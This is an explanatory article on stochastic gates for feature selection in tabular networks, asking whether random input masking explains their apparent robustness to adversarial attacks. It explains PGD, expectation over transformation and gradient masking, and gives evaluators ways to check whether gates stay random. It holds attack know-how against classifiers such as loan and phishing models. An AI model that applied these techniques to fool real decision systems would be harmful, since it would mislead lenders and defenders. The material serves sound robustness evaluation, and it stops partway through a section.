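# Stochastic gates for feature selection and whether random input masking makes a model robust to attack

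## Feature selection, adversarial attacks and what counts as robustness

A stochastic gate multiplies one input feature of a neural network by a random number between 0 and 1. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2018) introduced these gates as a way to select features. Training adjusts the mean of each multiplier and brings the multipliers of useless features to 0, so the network ends up using only the inputs that help it predict. The method suits tabular data, meaning rows of named features such as income, loan amount and repayment term.

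Networks with stochastic gates have done unusually well under attack, although nothing in that design concerns security. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, made small, deliberate changes to loan applications to fool five neural networks, none of which had been specially trained to resist attacks. The accuracy of the network with stochastic gates fell from 66.4% to 53.6%, while the other four fell to 8% or less. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, also found the gated network to be the most robust of seven conventional tabular models.

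Someone who has to approve such a model for a bank or a hospital must decide whether to trust that score. The model may be hard to fool, or the attack may have failed for a reason that a better attacker would get around. A common explanation for the score is that the randomness of the gates confuses the attacker. If so, the score is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that confuses one attack may still have weaknesses that another could find.

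### Choosing features

Yamada and colleagues sort feature selection methods into three families. Filter methods score each feature with a statistical measure and discard the low scorers before any model is trained. Wrapper methods retrain the model on different subsets of features and compare the results, which takes a lot of computation with neural networks. Embedded methods select features while the model trains, as part of the same optimisation.

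The best-known embedded method is the LASSO, a linear model with a penalty on the size of its weights. Stochastic gates select features in nonlinear networks, with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Because the selection is part of the model, a gate stuck at 0 multiplies its feature by 0, so an attacker can't affect the output by changing that feature.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

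An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a distance measure $D$ and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x,x') \le \varepsilon$ and the model assigns $x'$ a label other than $y$. Without the budget, replacing a bad loan application with a good one would count as an attack.

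Three distances come up often. Suppose an attacker rescales all features to the range 0 to 1, then changes one by 0.3, another by 0.4, and leaves the rest unchanged.

- The L0 norm counts the changed features: 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

The choice of norm matters for a model that selects features, because an L0 budget limits how many inputs the attacker can change, while an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change all of them slightly. Simonetto and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5 and chose L2, which they said suits both numerical and categorical features. This budget is based more on convention than on measurement. For images, a small norm roughly corresponds to a change that people cannot see, but *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers,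 notes that researchers rarely examine whether this holds for tabular data.

Tabular data also has constraints that images lack. Some features are beyond the attacker's control, some take only whole numbers, and some depend on each other. In the phishing data in *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), for instance, a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it. A valid adversarial example has to satisfy these constraints and stay within the perturbation budget.

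### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. A query attack uses only the model's outputs for inputs the attacker submits. Some query attacks need confidence scores, while decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues remark that query attacks on images often take orders of magnitude more steps than white-box attacks, and that more than 100,000 queries is not unusual. Query attacks can be quick on tabular data, where the decision-based attack in *Boundary on the Table* (2025) often succeeded more than 95% of the time against tree ensembles and transformers within ten iterations.

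In a transfer attack, someone builds adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. Djilani and colleagues took loan applications that fooled a small network called VIME and fed them to TabPFNv2, a large pre-trained tabular model. TabPFNv2's accuracy dropped from about 60% to 10%, about the same level as under a direct attack.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. It can belong to any of these types, and it is the test that matters when judging whether a defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) develops such attacks for thirteen published defences. The principle comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the mechanism and keep only a small, replaceable key secret. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness at prediction time as a legitimate secret, provided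 the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. A random vector that the defender draws once and reuses does not qualify, because an attacker can work it out from the outputs.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss, the number that measures how wrong a prediction is. PGD keeps the weights still and changes the input to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for L-infinity budgets, where it goes as follows:

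1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each feature, its sign tells whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss.
3. Move every feature by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result has left the budget, project it back to the nearest point inside.
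5. Repeat from step 2, usually for tens or hundreds of rounds, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ for the projection. A single large step without repetition is the older and weaker fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For tables, Simonetto and colleagues subtract a penalty for broken constraints from the loss and repair the input after each step.

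PGD has a good record on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient methods would not do much better, though they note that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. PGD also depends on a useful gradient in step 2. If the gradient is zero, misleading or different at every evaluation, PGD can miss nearby adversarial examples within the budget.

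Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD inside the training loop and fits the weights to the perturbed inputs. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, it solves $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$, which means finding the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss when each input $x$ is changed by the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that increases its loss the most.

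*TabularBench* describes defences of this family as the only ones researchers recognise as reliable. Stochastic gates are therefore puzzling, because they seem to provide robustness without such a defence.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no change within that budget causes an error. A real attack tries only a limited number of changes. An input is certainly vulnerable if one of them fools the model, but it may still be vulnerable to an untested change if none does. The measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true one.

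More test data will not close the gap between accuracy under a particular attack and true robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that ordinary test error is right on average, but error under a particular attack is biased towards optimism. Only a stronger attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the prediction.

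The same model's measured robustness can vary widely with the length of the attack. On a botnet detection task, Simonetto and colleagues attacked a network called RLN with a method that combines gradients and an evolutionary search. RLN's robust accuracy was 94% with 100 rounds of search, below 40% with 200, and zero with 1,000.

Tabular benchmarks also have scoring rules worth checking before comparing their numbers. Simonetto and colleagues attack only the class that matters to a defender, such as phishing addresses or bad loans, and Djilani and colleagues likewise report accuracy on a single class. A model that labels everything as phishing would be useless but score 100% on such a measure under any attack. Simonetto and colleagues also count an attack as failed when it produces an input that breaks the constraints. This is fair if the real system would reject such an input, but it makes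 a model look more robust when the attack handles constraints badly.

### Why an attack can fail

When a model survives an attack, there are three possible situations, and a robust accuracy figure on its own cannot separate them.

**No adversarial example exists within the budget.** This is robustness in the full sense. The decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is farther from the input than the budget allows, so even a stronger attack within the same budget would fail.

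An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. When it misses them because the model's gradients do not lead to them, this is called gradient masking. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) explains that a robust model has moved the decision boundary away from the data point, while a masked model has left the boundary in place but changed the gradient so that it points elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues use a broader term, obscurity, for the gap between true risk and the risk that a given attack measures, whatever the cause.

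**Adversarial examples exist, but finding them takes more resources than the attacker has.** In this case, the model is protected for as long as the attacker's resources remain limited.

Gomes's measurements on image classifiers show that robustness and masking look different under stronger attacks. All the attacks in the table below had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of strong white-box and query attacks.

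| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |

The middle model scores highest under FGSM by a wide margin because it has learned to make FGSM's single gradient step ineffective, but all its adversarial examples still exist. Its score is even higher under attack than without one, which should raise suspicion. The model in the bottom row has a modest score that barely changes as the attacks get stronger.

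Gradient masking remains a problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that should be weaker because it estimates gradients from outputs alone. SPSA was weaker on nearly every model, but it did better than PGD on one type of kernel classifier, which is a sign of masking. Randomness can also cause masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists random gradients as one of three ways a defence can hide its adversarial examples from PGD. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work on gradient masking as still evolving, with no single procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

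Defences that make attacks slower or require more queries are harder to judge, because their value depends on who is attacking. Mądry and colleagues point to cryptography, which routinely assumes that an attacker has bounded computing power. But cryptographers rely on problems where the computation needed grows explosively, and making each attack ten times slower gives far less protection. Athalye and colleagues argue that if two models are equally vulnerable, but one takes ten seconds to break and the other takes one, the slower one is no more robust. That seems right for a white-box attacker with enough time. Query limits are different, because a lender can notice, or charge for, the hundred-thousandth application from the same person. A model that is easy to break with access to its weights may therefore be hard to break without it.

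### Robustness when the model is random

The definitions above assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. They still apply to a network with fixed gates, where the noise is switched off after training. A network with resampled gates draws a new random mask (the vector of gate values) for every prediction, so it may classify the same input correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Whether it misclassifies $x'$ can therefore depend on the mask drawn.

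The natural repair is to replace the yes-or-no error with a probability. For each input, look for the single perturbation with the highest expected error over masks, then average over the test data:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \Pr_m\left[f(x' \odot m) \ne y\right]\right]$$

Here $m$ is the random mask, $\odot$ multiplies it with the input feature by feature, and $f$ is the rest of the network. A lower $R$ means a more robust model, and robust accuracy is $1 - R$. The definition matches the threat model of Athalye and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the value drawn.

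The attacker must choose a perturbation before the mask is sampled. Suppose a model has only two equally likely masks, and one perturbation fools it only under mask A and another only under mask B. An attacker who could see the mask in advance would always succeed, while one who cannot succeeds half the time, so the randomness makes the model more robust. If a third perturbation works under both masks, the attacker can raise the expected error to 100% and the benefit disappears, even if PGD fails to find that perturbation because the gradients keep changing. Experiments are needed to determine whether such perturbations exist for a given network with resampled gates.

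The definition also determines how to score an attack. One prediction per perturbed input is a noisy measure, so an evaluator should fix the perturbation, draw many masks and report the average error. Other scoring rules can give very different results. In some of their tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. A perturbation that fools the model 90% of the time would meet that standard only about 35% of the time. If a fraudster can resubmit the same application until it goes through, the opposite rule is appropriate, and one error is enough to count as a success. With a fresh mask each time, a perturbation that works on 10% of draws has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

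## How stochastic gates select features and whether they stay random after training

Random masking can only confuse an attacker if the gates are still random when the attack runs. In the method that Yamada and colleagues published, the gates are random only during training, when the noise helps select which features to keep. The trained network uses fixed gates and gives the same answer to the same input every time, so a changing mask cannot explain why an attack on it failed. Implementations can differ from the published method, so an evaluator has to check the particular model.

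### From subsets of features to probabilities

Let $s$ be a list with one entry per feature: 1 if the network may use the feature and 0 if it may not. The ideal selection minimises the prediction loss plus a charge $\lambda$ for every feature kept:

$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x \odot s),\, y)\right] + \lambda \|s\|_0$$

As before, $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $\|s\|_0$ counts the ones in $s$. The LASSO's penalty makes the problem easy to solve but also shrinks the weights of useful features. Counting features avoids this shrinkage but is much harder to optimise, because the count changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient, and 500 features have more than 10¹⁵⁰ subsets, too many to try.

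Yamada and colleagues first replace each entry of $s$ with a Bernoulli gate, which is open for feature $d$ with probability $\pi_d$. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, so it varies smoothly with them. The researchers prove that this replacement leaves the best answer unchanged under two assumptions about some set of $k$ features. Each feature in the set must carry information about the label that all the other features together lack, and the features outside the set must add no information about the label beyond what the set provides. The best probabilities are then exactly 1 inside the set and 0 outside it, so even in theory the gates stop being random once the search has succeeded.

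Binary random gates are hard to train by gradient descent. The exact gradient for one gate is the difference between the expected loss with that gate open and with it closed, averaged over every combination of the other gates. Training can sample only a few of these combinations, so even the sign of the estimated gradient is unreliable.

### The Gaussian gate

The solution is a gate that can also be partly open:

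$$z_d = \max(0, \min(1, \mu_d + \epsilon_d)), \qquad \epsilon_d \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each gate has a learned mean $\mu_d$. Training adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon_d$ with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, then clips the sum to the range 0 to 1. With a mean of 0.5, noise of 0.2 gives a gate value of 0.7. Noise of −0.7 gives −0.2, which is clipped to 0 and closes the gate, while noise of 0.9 gives 1.4, which is clipped to 1 and opens it fully.

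The charge for open gates also becomes smooth. A gate is at least partly open when $\mu_d + \epsilon_d$ is above 0, which happens with probability $\Phi(\mu_d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The full objective is therefore

$$\min_{\theta,\,\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x \odot z),\, y)\right] + \lambda \sum_d \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_d}{\sigma}\right)$$

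Training proceeds as follows:

1. Set every mean to 0.5.
2. Draw noise for each gate and compute the random mask $z$.
3. Multiply the features by the mask, run the network and compute the loss.
4. Add the penalty for open gates.
5. Adjust the weights and the means by gradient descent, then return to step 2 with fresh noise.

Step 5 works because the noise is simply added to the mean. If a gate is partly open, raising its mean slightly raises the gate by the same amount, so $\partial z_d / \partial \mu_d = 1$. If clipping has set the gate to 0 or 1, a slight change in the mean has no effect and the derivative is 0. Writing a random quantity as a learned number plus separate noise, so that gradients can pass through it, is known as the reparameterisation trick. The gradient for one mean, averaged over $K$ masks, is

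$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_d^{(k)}} \frac{\partial z_d^{(k)}}{\partial \mu_d} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\, e^{-\mu_d^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Yamada and colleagues found that one mask per step was enough.

The second term is the penalty's downward push, and it explains the choice of $\sigma = 0.5$. The push removes a useless feature only if it outweighs whatever small benefit the feature seems to bring early in training. At the starting mean of 0.5, the push is greatest when $\sigma$ is also 0.5, where it equals 0.48λ. It would be 0.19λ with $\sigma = 2$ and only 0.000015λ with $\sigma = 0.1$, so in the latter case the means for useless features would hardly move.

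### How the gates open and close

The table shows how a single gate with $\sigma = 0.5$ behaves. The second column is the value of the fixed gate, which has no noise. The other columns describe a gate that draws fresh noise each time.

| Mean μ | Fixed gate | Closed | Partly open | Fully open | Average value with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 15.7% | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 2.3% | 0.20 |
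| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 68.3% | 15.9% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 84.1% | 0.96 |

At the start of training, every gate is in the middle row. It is as likely to be closed as fully open, and about two thirds of the time it is somewhere in between. The noise makes a large difference in the row for a mean of 0, where the fixed gate removes the feature entirely but the noisy gate lets at least part of it through half the time.

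Training tends to drive the means away from the middle. If opening a gate lowers the loss at a steady rate $g$, this benefit pushes the mean up only when the gate is partly open, because clipped draws carry no gradient. At the starting mean of 0.5, the mean rises if $g$ is more than 0.71λ. Once the mean reaches 1, it keeps rising if $g$ is more than 0.23λ. If the mean has fallen to 0, $g$ must be more than 1.67λ for it to rise again, and at −0.5 more than 3.08λ. In a real network the benefit changes as the weights adapt, but this simplified case shows why gates tend to settle near 0 or 1.

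The noise also lets training correct early mistakes. Without it, a gate whose mean falls below 0 gets no gradient from the loss, and the penalty keeps pushing the mean down. With noise, a gate with a mean of −0.5 still opens on about 16% of draws, and most of those draws provide a gradient that depends on whether the feature helps. Yamada and colleagues call this a "second chance". In their linear regression with 60 samples, the gate of a useful feature closed early and reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data, while the same gate without noise stayed shut.

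They also measured how often each method found the right features in that kind of regression, with 10 useful features out of 64 and 200 simulations at each sample size. Gates without noise needed fewer samples than the LASSO to find all 10, and gates with noise needed even fewer. The noise therefore helps select features, whether or not it makes the model robust to attack.

### Why Gaussian noise

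Louizos, Welling and Kingma had already proposed a similar gate in 2017, the hard-concrete gate, to remove weights from large networks. It starts from logistic noise, adds a learned number, divides by a temperature and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. It then stretches this range slightly past both ends and clips values that fall outside 0 and 1, so the gate can be exactly 0 or 1. The version in Captum, an open-source library for interpreting PyTorch models, has a default temperature of 2/3 and stretches the lower end to −0.1.

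Logistic noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, so extreme draws are more common. Yamada and colleagues argue that this makes the gradients noisier and the selection less stable. Instability matters little when the aim is to shrink a network, because many of the weights are interchangeable, but a feature selection method that picks different features on every run is hard to trust. Instability also makes a robustness benchmark hard to trust, because two runs that keep different features give the attacker different targets.

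To compare Gaussian and hard-concrete gates, researchers trained networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels, 20 times with each kind of gate. The Gaussian gates chose much more consistent pixels across runs, and the number of pixels chosen had a variance of 1, compared with 3.8 for hard-concrete gates. Accuracy was similar, at 92.4% with Gaussian gates and 91.7% with hard-concrete gates.

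The gap was wider in a test on breast cancer survival. The data had 221 features, 200 of them genes picked at random from those not known to matter. Across five splits of the data, the model with Gaussian gates kept 2 features every time, while the one with hard-concrete gates kept 14 on average. The Gaussian model also ranked patients' survival times slightly better, with a concordance index of 0.633 against 0.615, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

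### How well the gates find useful features

The main synthetic tests hid 5 informative features among 495 nuisance features. One was MADELON, a classification problem from a 2003 feature selection challenge. The other was a regression problem with the target

$$Y = 10\sin(X_1X_2)^2 + 20X_3^2 + 10\,\mathrm{sign}(X_4X_5 - 0.2) + \xi$$

where $\xi$ is random noise. A linear method struggles here because four of the five useful features act in pairs. Each dataset had 600 samples, of which 450 were for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing, and Yamada and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times.

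The researchers scored the selection with F1, which combines the share of useful features that a method finds with the share of its chosen features that are useful. A network that keeps all 500 features finds all 5 useful ones, but 99% of what it keeps is useless, so its F1 is only about 0.02. The gated networks had a higher F1 than every other method in the comparison. Tree-based methods ranked the features by importance about as well as the gates did, so the gates' advantage was in deciding how many features to keep.

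A harder version of MADELON added 15 features built from combinations of the original 5, leaving 480 nuisance features, and flipped 1% of the labels. The gates selected only relevant features over a wide range of $\lambda$, and exactly 5 features over a wide range too. Accuracy peaked when the gates selected 5 features. In practice someone still has to choose $\lambda$, because too low a value leaves gates open for useless features and too high a value closes gates for useful ones. Two gated networks trained with different penalties may therefore expose very different numbers of features to an attacker.

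### What happens to the noise after training

When training ends, Yamada and colleagues remove the noise and set each gate to

$$\hat{z}_d = \max(0, \min(1, \mu_d))$$

On their synthetic datasets, all these values ended at 0 or 1. When the signal in the data is weak, training until the gates settle can make the network overfit, so they recommend stopping early and applying a cutoff such as 0.5. A gate that stops partway still has a fixed value, so a gate of 0.3 multiplies its feature by 0.3 in every prediction.

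Later users of the method also remove the noise after training. In *GRAFT*, Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao (2026) built stochastic gates into a model that predicts how long patients will survive. They draw random masks in training but use the formula above for prediction, so that the predictions are reproducible, have no sampling variance and need no averaging over repeated runs.

Ashhad and colleagues describe the fixed gate as the expected value of the random one, but the two are exactly equal only at a mean of 0.5. At a mean of 0, the fixed gate is 0 while the random gate averages 0.20, because clipping sets negative values to 0 and keeps the positive ones. Switching off the noise therefore gives a model somewhat different from the average of the noisy one. An evaluator who compares the models with and without noise should measure the ordinary accuracy of each before attacking them.

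If someone leaves the noise on after training, the gates become resampled gates, and the predictions change even when the means have moved well away from the middle. For example, if 20 gates have $\sigma = 0.5$ and means of either −0.5 or 1.5, each gate stays at its fixed value about 84% of the time, but all 20 do so together in only about 3% of predictions. The other 97% use a mask that differs from the fixed one. Such a network may be worth studying as a defence, but it is not the standard method, and results for one do not carry over to the other.

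### Gates that depend on the input

Some later designs compute the gates from the data, so the mask can change from one input to the next even without noise. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) uses a second network that takes context variables, such as a patient's age and gender, and outputs the mean of each gate. In the paper's heart disease model, cholesterol becomes relevant at around age 50 for men and past 70 for women.

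Conditional gates help when the useful features differ between groups. In one synthetic test with 25 features, the target depended on one pair of features in two of the four contexts and on another pair in the other two. Standard gates explained about 35% of the variance, conditional gates explained 87%, and a version that also learned how heavily to weight each selected feature explained more than 99%. The gain was smaller on some real datasets. On heart disease data, accuracy was 87.6% with conditional gates and 86.5% with standard ones, a difference well within the variation between test splits, though the conditional gates used about 10 features instead of 17.

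Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, compute separate gates for each sample from all of its features. In their example dataset, the target depends on features 1 to 3 for one group of samples and on features 3 to 5 for another, and no label shows which group a sample belongs to. A single set of gates would have to keep all five features for every sample. Naor and Lindenbaum also use sample-specific gates in TANDEM, a model that learns from unlabelled tables.

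Both methods add noise during training. Sristi and colleagues write that the noise is needed only then, and Yang and colleagues remove it for inference. The trained models are therefore deterministic, even though their masks vary between inputs.

Unlike fixed gates, input-dependent gates may let an attacker change which features the model uses. In a standard gated network, a feature behind a closed gate has no effect on the output. In a locally sparse network, the gating network still reads that feature, so changing it can open or close other gates and alter the prediction. With conditional gates, only the context variables affect the gates. If the attacker can't change those variables, as with age in a medical record, the mask stays the same throughout the attack.

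| Gates | Same input twice | Two different inputs | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Same mask | Same mask | Standard stochastic gates after training |
| Resampled | New random mask | New random mask | Gates with the noise left on |
| Input-dependent, without noise | Same mask | Mask may differ | Conditional gates and locally sparse networks after training |

### What the code does

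PyTorch code usually switches the noise off through the training flag, a setting on every model. Calling `model.train()` turns the flag on and `model.eval()` turns it off, as users explain in the forum thread *Writing a simple Gaussian noise layer in Pytorch*. The Gaussian gates in Captum add noise with a default standard deviation of 0.5 to the learned means when the flag is on, and use the means alone when it is off. Another library, SToG, follows the same rule, according to its documentation (intsystems' *Overview*), and clips the means to the range 0 to 1 at inference.

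The documentation for the two codebases that matter most here is less helpful. The original STG library's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates (STG)*, shows how to train a model with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ but does not cover the noise at prediction. TabularBench's documentation, serval-uni-lu's *Models*, traces its implementation to TabSurvey, an earlier collection of tabular models. It lists the layer sizes, learning rate and $\lambda$ as the settings to tune for the gated network but does not mention the training flag.

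It is therefore unclear whether the noise in these two implementations depends on the training flag. The gates are more likely to be fixed after training, because they are in the published method, Captum and SToG. But an implementation error could have left the noise on, in which case the benchmark scores would be for a model with random gates.

Such an error can occur even when the gate code is correct. PyTorch creates models with the training flag on, so if an evaluation script never calls `model.eval()`, a network meant to have fixed gates will predict with resampled ones. Conversely, a team that wants random masks as a defence may lose them when a standard evaluation script turns the flag off.

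Saved means can also mislead, because authors define them differently. Yang and colleagues add 0.5 inside the gate, $\max(0, \min(1, 0.5 + \mu + \epsilon))$, so a mean of 0 in their notation corresponds to 0.5 in the original formula. Yamada and colleagues use no shift in their main text, but their supplement counts a feature as selected if $\mu + 0.5$ is above 0. A saved mean of −0.2 is a closed gate without the shift and a gate of 0.3 with it. An evaluator should find the line of code that turns means into gates before counting the features a model uses.

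### Testing for randomness

The most direct check is to predict the same input many times and compare the outputs. It needs no knowledge of the gate code, and it takes only a few minutes:

1. Load the model in the same way as the attack code does, including any call that sets the training flag.
2. Choose several ordinary inputs with nonzero values in most features. Many pipelines scale features to the range 0 to 1, and a feature with the value 0 stays 0 whatever its gate does.
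3. Predict each input 100 times in separate calls, without resetting the random seed.
4. Compare the raw scores instead of the predicted labels, because noise can change a score without changing the label.

Separate calls matter because implementations differ in how they share masks within a batch. Captum draws new noise for every row, but Ashhad and colleagues use one mask for the whole batch during training. With a shared mask, 100 copies of an input in one batch would all get the same score even with the noise on.

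A hundred calls are usually enough to see the score change. Suppose only one gate affects the score, with mean 2 and $\sigma = 0.5$. That gate is fully open on 97.7% of draws, yet the chance of seeing at least one different score in 100 calls is still about 90%. With several such gates, or with means closer to the middle of the gate's range, a different score is almost certain.

If the scores agree except for tiny rounding differences, the model does not mask at random when it predicts. Its gates may be fixed or input-dependent, and comparing the masks for a few different inputs will show which. A good robustness score must then have another explanation, such as the features that the gates removed or an attack that was too weak.

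If the scores vary, the gates are the likely cause, but dropout, which switches off random units inside a network during training, depends on the same flag and could also be responsible. If the variation stops when $\sigma$ is set to 0 and everything else is left unchanged, the gates caused it.

The evaluator should also check the gradients by computing the gradient for the same input several times inside the attack loop. Some code may leave the training flag on while the attack computes its gradients, then turn it off to score the result. The attack's gradients then contain noise that the final model does not have, which may make the model look more robust than it is.

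## Why a fresh random mask at each prediction weakens gradients and searches

Resampled gates draw a new mask for every prediction, so an attacker who queries the model twice gets answers from two slightly different networks. Standard attacks are designed for a network that stays the same. Each step of a gradient attack is computed for one mask and may not work on the next, and a search may keep an input only because the mask drawn for that query was favourable. Fixed gates avoid both problems, either of which can make a vulnerable model look robust.

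### A closed gate hides its feature for one step

The rest of the network receives feature $d$ only after the gate has multiplied it, as $u_d = m_d x_d$. By the chain rule, the gradient for that feature is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_d} = m_d\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_d}$$

A gate of 0.3 shrinks its feature's gradient to 30% of what it would otherwise be, and a closed gate sets it to 0, however important the feature is. PGD with an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so the shrinking does not weaken the attack. A closed gate does weaken it, because the attack cannot change that feature at that step. At the next step, a new mask hides different features.

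The other factor, $\partial L / \partial u_d$, also changes with the mask, because the other gates alter the network's inputs. A linear model avoids this complication and shows how much harm the closed gates do by themselves.

### One gradient compared with the average

Suppose a model adds up many features, all with the same weight $w$, and each feature's gate is open with probability $p$ and closed otherwise. For a single mask, the gradient of the score is $w$ for features with open gates and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all masks, the gradient is $pw$ for every feature. The attacker wants this average because it is the direction that changes the expected score fastest.

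An attacker who averages the gradients from $K$ masks gets $w$ times the share of those masks in which each gate was open. That share has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/K$. With many features, the cosine of the angle between the sampled average and the true one is about

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + p(1-p)/K}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1-p}{pK}}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. With a cosine of 0.71, for example, a step of a given L2 length changes the expected score 71% as much as the best step of that length would.

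| Chance that a gate is open | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Gates that are open half the time weaken the attack only slightly, and using ten gradients per step restores almost all of its strength. The attack weakens more when gates are open only a tenth of the time, and the attacker then needs about a hundred gradients per step to overcome this.

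The same calculation works for Gaussian gates if their mean and variance replace $p$ and $p(1-p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and every $\mu_d$ at its starting value of 0.5, a single gradient has a cosine of 0.81. If training has moved half of the means to −0.5 and half to 1.5, the cosine is 0.98. Nearly every mask still differs from the fixed one, but the gradient hardly changes direction because the gates that vary most relative to their average belong to features that the model barely uses. If the linear model is a guide, leaving the noise on in a trained network should therefore do little to protect its gradients.

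### Expectation over transformation

Averaging gradients over many random draws before each step is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Athalye and colleagues use it to attack randomised defences. For random masks, it estimates the gradient of the expected loss:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_m\left[L(f(x \odot m), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_m\left[\nabla_x L(f(x \odot m), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(f(x \odot m_k), y)$$

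The equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The approximation replaces the average over all masks with an average over $K$ fresh ones. PGD then uses this average in place of the single gradient and otherwise runs as before.

Averaging gradients also helps attackers against real networks, although the measurements here come from image classifiers with other kinds of randomness. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise and, ideally, any adversarial perturbation. PGD left 69% accuracy when it used one gradient per step and 56% when it averaged ten.

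The benefit levels off as $K$ grows, as in the table, but where it does so depends on the budget. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that going from 10 to 20 samples lowered a random defence's accuracy by only 1 point at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, but by 6 points at 8/255.

EOT requires $K$ gradient computations per step instead of one, which can be a lot for a large model. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with 200 steps and 20 samples per step, or 4,000 gradients per image. Each gradient ran through 100 rounds of noise removal, so one image took 400,000 evaluations of the generative model. A small tabular network has no such inner loop, and computing 4,000 gradients for it takes little compute, so an attacker with the weights can average out the gate noise.

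### Averaging across steps

An attack can also average over masks by taking many small steps, without computing several gradients per step. In the linear model, the gradient for a feature is either correct or zero, so plain PGD never moves a feature the wrong way and eventually reaches the same perturbation as it would without masking. If each step is a tenth of an L-infinity budget, a feature whose gate is always open reaches the limit in 10 steps. A feature whose gate is open half the time takes about 20 steps, and one whose gate is open a tenth of the time takes about 100.

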